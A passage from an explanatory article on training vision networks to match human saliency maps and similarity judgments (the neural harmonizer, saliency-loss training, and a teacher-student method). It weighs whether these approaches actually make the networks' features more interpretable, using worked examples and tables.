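In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider important. Their human data came from two games. In both, one player sees a photograph of an object and selects the regions that matter for recognising it. A partner sees these regions appear on a blank canvas and tries to recognise the object as quickly as possible. A pixel's importance is the share of players who selected it. People mostly chose the faces of animals and the working parts of objects, such as a shovel's blade.

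Players in the first game, Clicktionary, have a human partner and cover 200 photographs, while ClickMe uses the network VGG-16 as the partner and covers 196,499. Fel and colleagues consider the ClickMe maps less reliable. One possible reason is that players learn which regions help VGG-16, and these may differ from the regions that would help a person.

The researchers used gradients for the networks. A pixel's gradient is how much the network's score changes when the pixel changes slightly, divided by the size of the pixel's change. If brightening a pixel on the blade by 0.01 raises the score for "shovel" by 0.06, the gradient is 6. A sky pixel has a gradient of 0 if the same change has no effect on the score. They chose this method because it has no settings to adjust for each network.

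Agreement was the rank correlation between a network's map and the human map of the same picture, divided by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the participants. Of 84 ready-made networks, DenseNet-121 agreed best with people, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8%, but its agreement was only 22%, the same as for BagNet-33, which was right on 63% of pictures. Only 42 of the networks beat a control that used the average human map, which mostly marks the centre, for every picture.

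These results cover networks from 2022 and earlier. Fel and colleagues suggest that newer networks had either become more accurate than people on ImageNet or learned shortcuts that work only on its photographs. The method could also contribute to the results, because gradients may be a noisier measure for some network designs than for others.

The percentages also overstate how close agreement is to perfect, because the researchers compared each network with all the human data but divided by the correlation between halves of that data. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a noise-free version of the average human map would score about 135%.

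### Adding the map to the training objective

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures classification errors. Fel and colleagues' method, the neural harmonizer, adds a term for the distance between the network's map and the human one:

loss = classification loss + λ₁ × map distance + λ₂ × sum of squared weights

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each term, and the last term is a standard penalty on large weights. To make the maps comparable, the researchers rescale each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then set negative values to zero, so that only regions of above-average importance count. The distance between the maps is the square root of the summed squared differences. The researchers add these distances over several resolutions, from fine to coarse.

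This invented example has only four regions and one resolution. Each cell gives the original value, then the value after these steps.

| Region | Human map | Network before | Network after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | 0.8 → 1.51 | 2 → 0 | 6 → 1.63 |
| Handle | 0.4 → 0.30 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| Grass | 0 → 0 | 6 → 1.63 | 0 → 0 |
| Sky | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Distance from human map | – | 2.24 | 0.33 |

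Before training, this network recognises the shovel mainly by the grass around it. Training can reduce the distance by changing the weights, because the gradients depend on them. For photographs without a human map, the researchers used only the other terms.

### More human-like maps, and a test of decisions

Training raised a vision transformer's agreement with the ClickMe maps from 28.7% to 72.6% on photographs outside the training set, and its accuracy also rose by 4%. Agreement also rose for the three convolutional networks, though one, EfficientNet-B0, hardly gained in accuracy.

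The networks evidently applied what they had learned to new pictures, but their training had rewarded map agreement, so Fel and colleagues ran a separate test of decisions. They showed 199 people pictures from Clicktionary with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible against a background of noise. People had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. The harmonised transformer's curve of accuracy against the share of visible pixels was much closer to people's than the ordinary transformer's was, although the training had not used any human decisions.

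This result is encouraging, but the curves average over pictures, so they can match even if people and the network fail on different pictures. The visible pixels were also the ones human players had chosen, which favors a network trained to rely on such regions. Fel and colleagues warn that two observers can select the same regions and still use them differently.

They expected more human-like models to solve problems of interpretability too, but they measured maps and decisions, not whether people understood the networks' features.

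### When map agreement is called interpretability

In *Increasing Interpretability of Neural Networks By Approximating Human Visual Saliency*, Boyd, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024) report that training on human saliency maps, which mark the regions people find useful for classifying a picture, makes networks up to 30% more interpretable. They define interpretability as closeness to human saliency. Their loss also combines a classification term with a map term, but they compute the network's map from the activations in its last convolutional layer.

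The score is the Dice coefficient, twice the number of shared pixels divided by the total number of pixels in the two regions. If people mark 100 pixels and the network's 100 strongest pixels include 60 of them, the score is 120/200, or 0.60. Scores rose on all five datasets, for a convolutional network and a transformer, without a loss of accuracy. The gain was about the same when people annotated only a fifth of the training pictures and a second network produced the maps for the rest.

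Under this definition, the improvement is unsurprising, because the training rewards the same overlap that the score measures. The human maps may also contain little information about how people recognise objects. One of the datasets, ImageNet-S, was designed for separating objects from their backgrounds, so a high score on it may mean only that the network responds to the object. That is still useful to know, and *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) treats large differences from human maps as a warning that a network may have learned an accidental relationship in its training data.

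When Boyd and colleagues tried the neural harmonizer, the networks' maps did not come to match people's, and accuracy fell. The researchers suspect their datasets were too small for the method.

Some studies asked people about the trained networks, but only about how much they trusted them. *Taking a HINT* trained networks that caption pictures or answer questions about them to depend on the regions people attend to. People then rated these networks as more reasonable and trustworthy. People's misplaced confidence about DINOv2's features showed that such ratings can't replace a test of understanding.

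### Why a human-looking map can hide unclear features

An explanation map shows where in a picture the network is sensitive, but not which property it responds to there. By the chain rule of calculus, a pixel's gradient combines the contributions of all the units in a layer:

gradient = sum over units of (effect of the unit on the score) × (effect of the pixel on the unit)

Different sets of units can therefore produce the same map. In the shovel example, the trained network has a gradient of 6 on the blade and 2 on the handle. One unit might contribute the 6 and another the 2, and people could recognise them as a blade unit and a handle unit. Or two units might each contribute 3 on the blade and 1 on the handle, and each might respond to something unrelated in other pictures.

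The rotated network from the beginning shows that this can happen for every picture. It gives the same output as the original network for any input, so all its gradients are the same too, even though it no longer has a unit for wheels. A sparse autoencoder might recover the wheel feature, but we could not tell from the map whether it had.

A network can also have clear features even if its map of important regions is unlike any person's. If it recognises shovels by the grass around them, people may easily understand its grass feature, though they would rightly object to its use. This fits the results for the six transformers, where agreement with people on which regions matter was only weakly related to interpretability.

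### Teaching similarity with millions of artificial judgments

A second approach changes how a network arranges images internally. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that more accurate classifiers were hardly better at matching people's odd-one-out choices (the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.099). The training data and objective mattered much more than network size and architecture, which made almost no difference.

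Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, therefore trained networks on similarity directly. The THINGS choices number in the millions but cover fewer than 2,000 pictures. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025), two of the researchers, Lampinen and Greff, explain that large networks trained on so few pictures quickly overfit and forget many of their earlier skills. The team avoided this in three steps:

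1. They took a large SigLIP model and kept its weights fixed. They then fitted a matrix and an offset that transform its representations to match the THINGS choices. This raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, where the human ceiling is about 67%.
2. They used this model as a teacher. It sorted the ImageNet photographs into clusters, and the researchers drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet, the teacher gave the probability that each picture was the odd one out.
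3. They trained other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The third step uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over the three pictures, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. Suppose the teacher gives pictures of a leaf, a fish and a lizard probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. A student that groups the lizard with the leaf because of their texture might give 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, for a divergence of 0.33. If training changes these to 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07, the divergence falls to 0.01. The researchers found that an ordinary transformer placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, and that training moved them towards other animals.

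### How much of the change came from people

The team collected the Levels dataset from 473 people to test the students. They also trained control versions of the students with a teacher that was never fitted to human choices. The table shows how often three of the students matched the majority's choice.

| Student and type of comparison | Original | Control | Human-fitted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
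| ViT-B, coarse | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| DINOv2, coarse | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP, coarse | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| ViT-B, fine | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| DINOv2, fine | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% |
| SigLIP, fine | 53.4% | 57.4% | 60.9% |

Without the control, a before-and-after comparison would overstate how much human judgments improved ViT-B. Its accuracy on coarse comparisons rose by almost 32 points, but about 20 of those points also appeared when it imitated a better model without human judgments. DINOv2 got worse in the control, so its gain depended on the human data.

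On coarse comparisons, one person matches the majority of the others 61.9% of the time. All the trained students matched the majority more often than that. Their uncertainty also became more human-like, and its rank correlation with people's response times on these comparisons rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

Training also made the networks more robust. Every model became more accurate, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. When the networks had to learn categories from a single example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. These tests compare the networks' decisions with the correct labels, not with people's mistakes, so they don't show whether error consistency rose.

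### The test that is still missing

Muttenthaler and colleagues describe their work as a step towards interpretable systems, but their main experiments measure representations and accuracy. None of the intervention studies discussed here tests whether people can predict or describe what a feature responds to. More human-like similarities don't guarantee that people can do this, as the rotated network shows.

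The networks trained on similarity are the best candidates for such a test, since coarse similarity was associated with interpretability among the six transformers. But that relation may not be reliable. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' measurements of the original models, agreement with THINGS was lowest for ViT-B, followed by ViT-S, SigLIP and DINOv2. Ranking the four models by how well people could locate their features gives the reverse order. The two teams may have used different versions of the models or measured similarity differently.

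The weights of the trained models are public, so researchers could extract features from a model before and after training and give both sets to people in the clicking and description tasks. They would also need to test the control version, because any further training might change how clear the features are.
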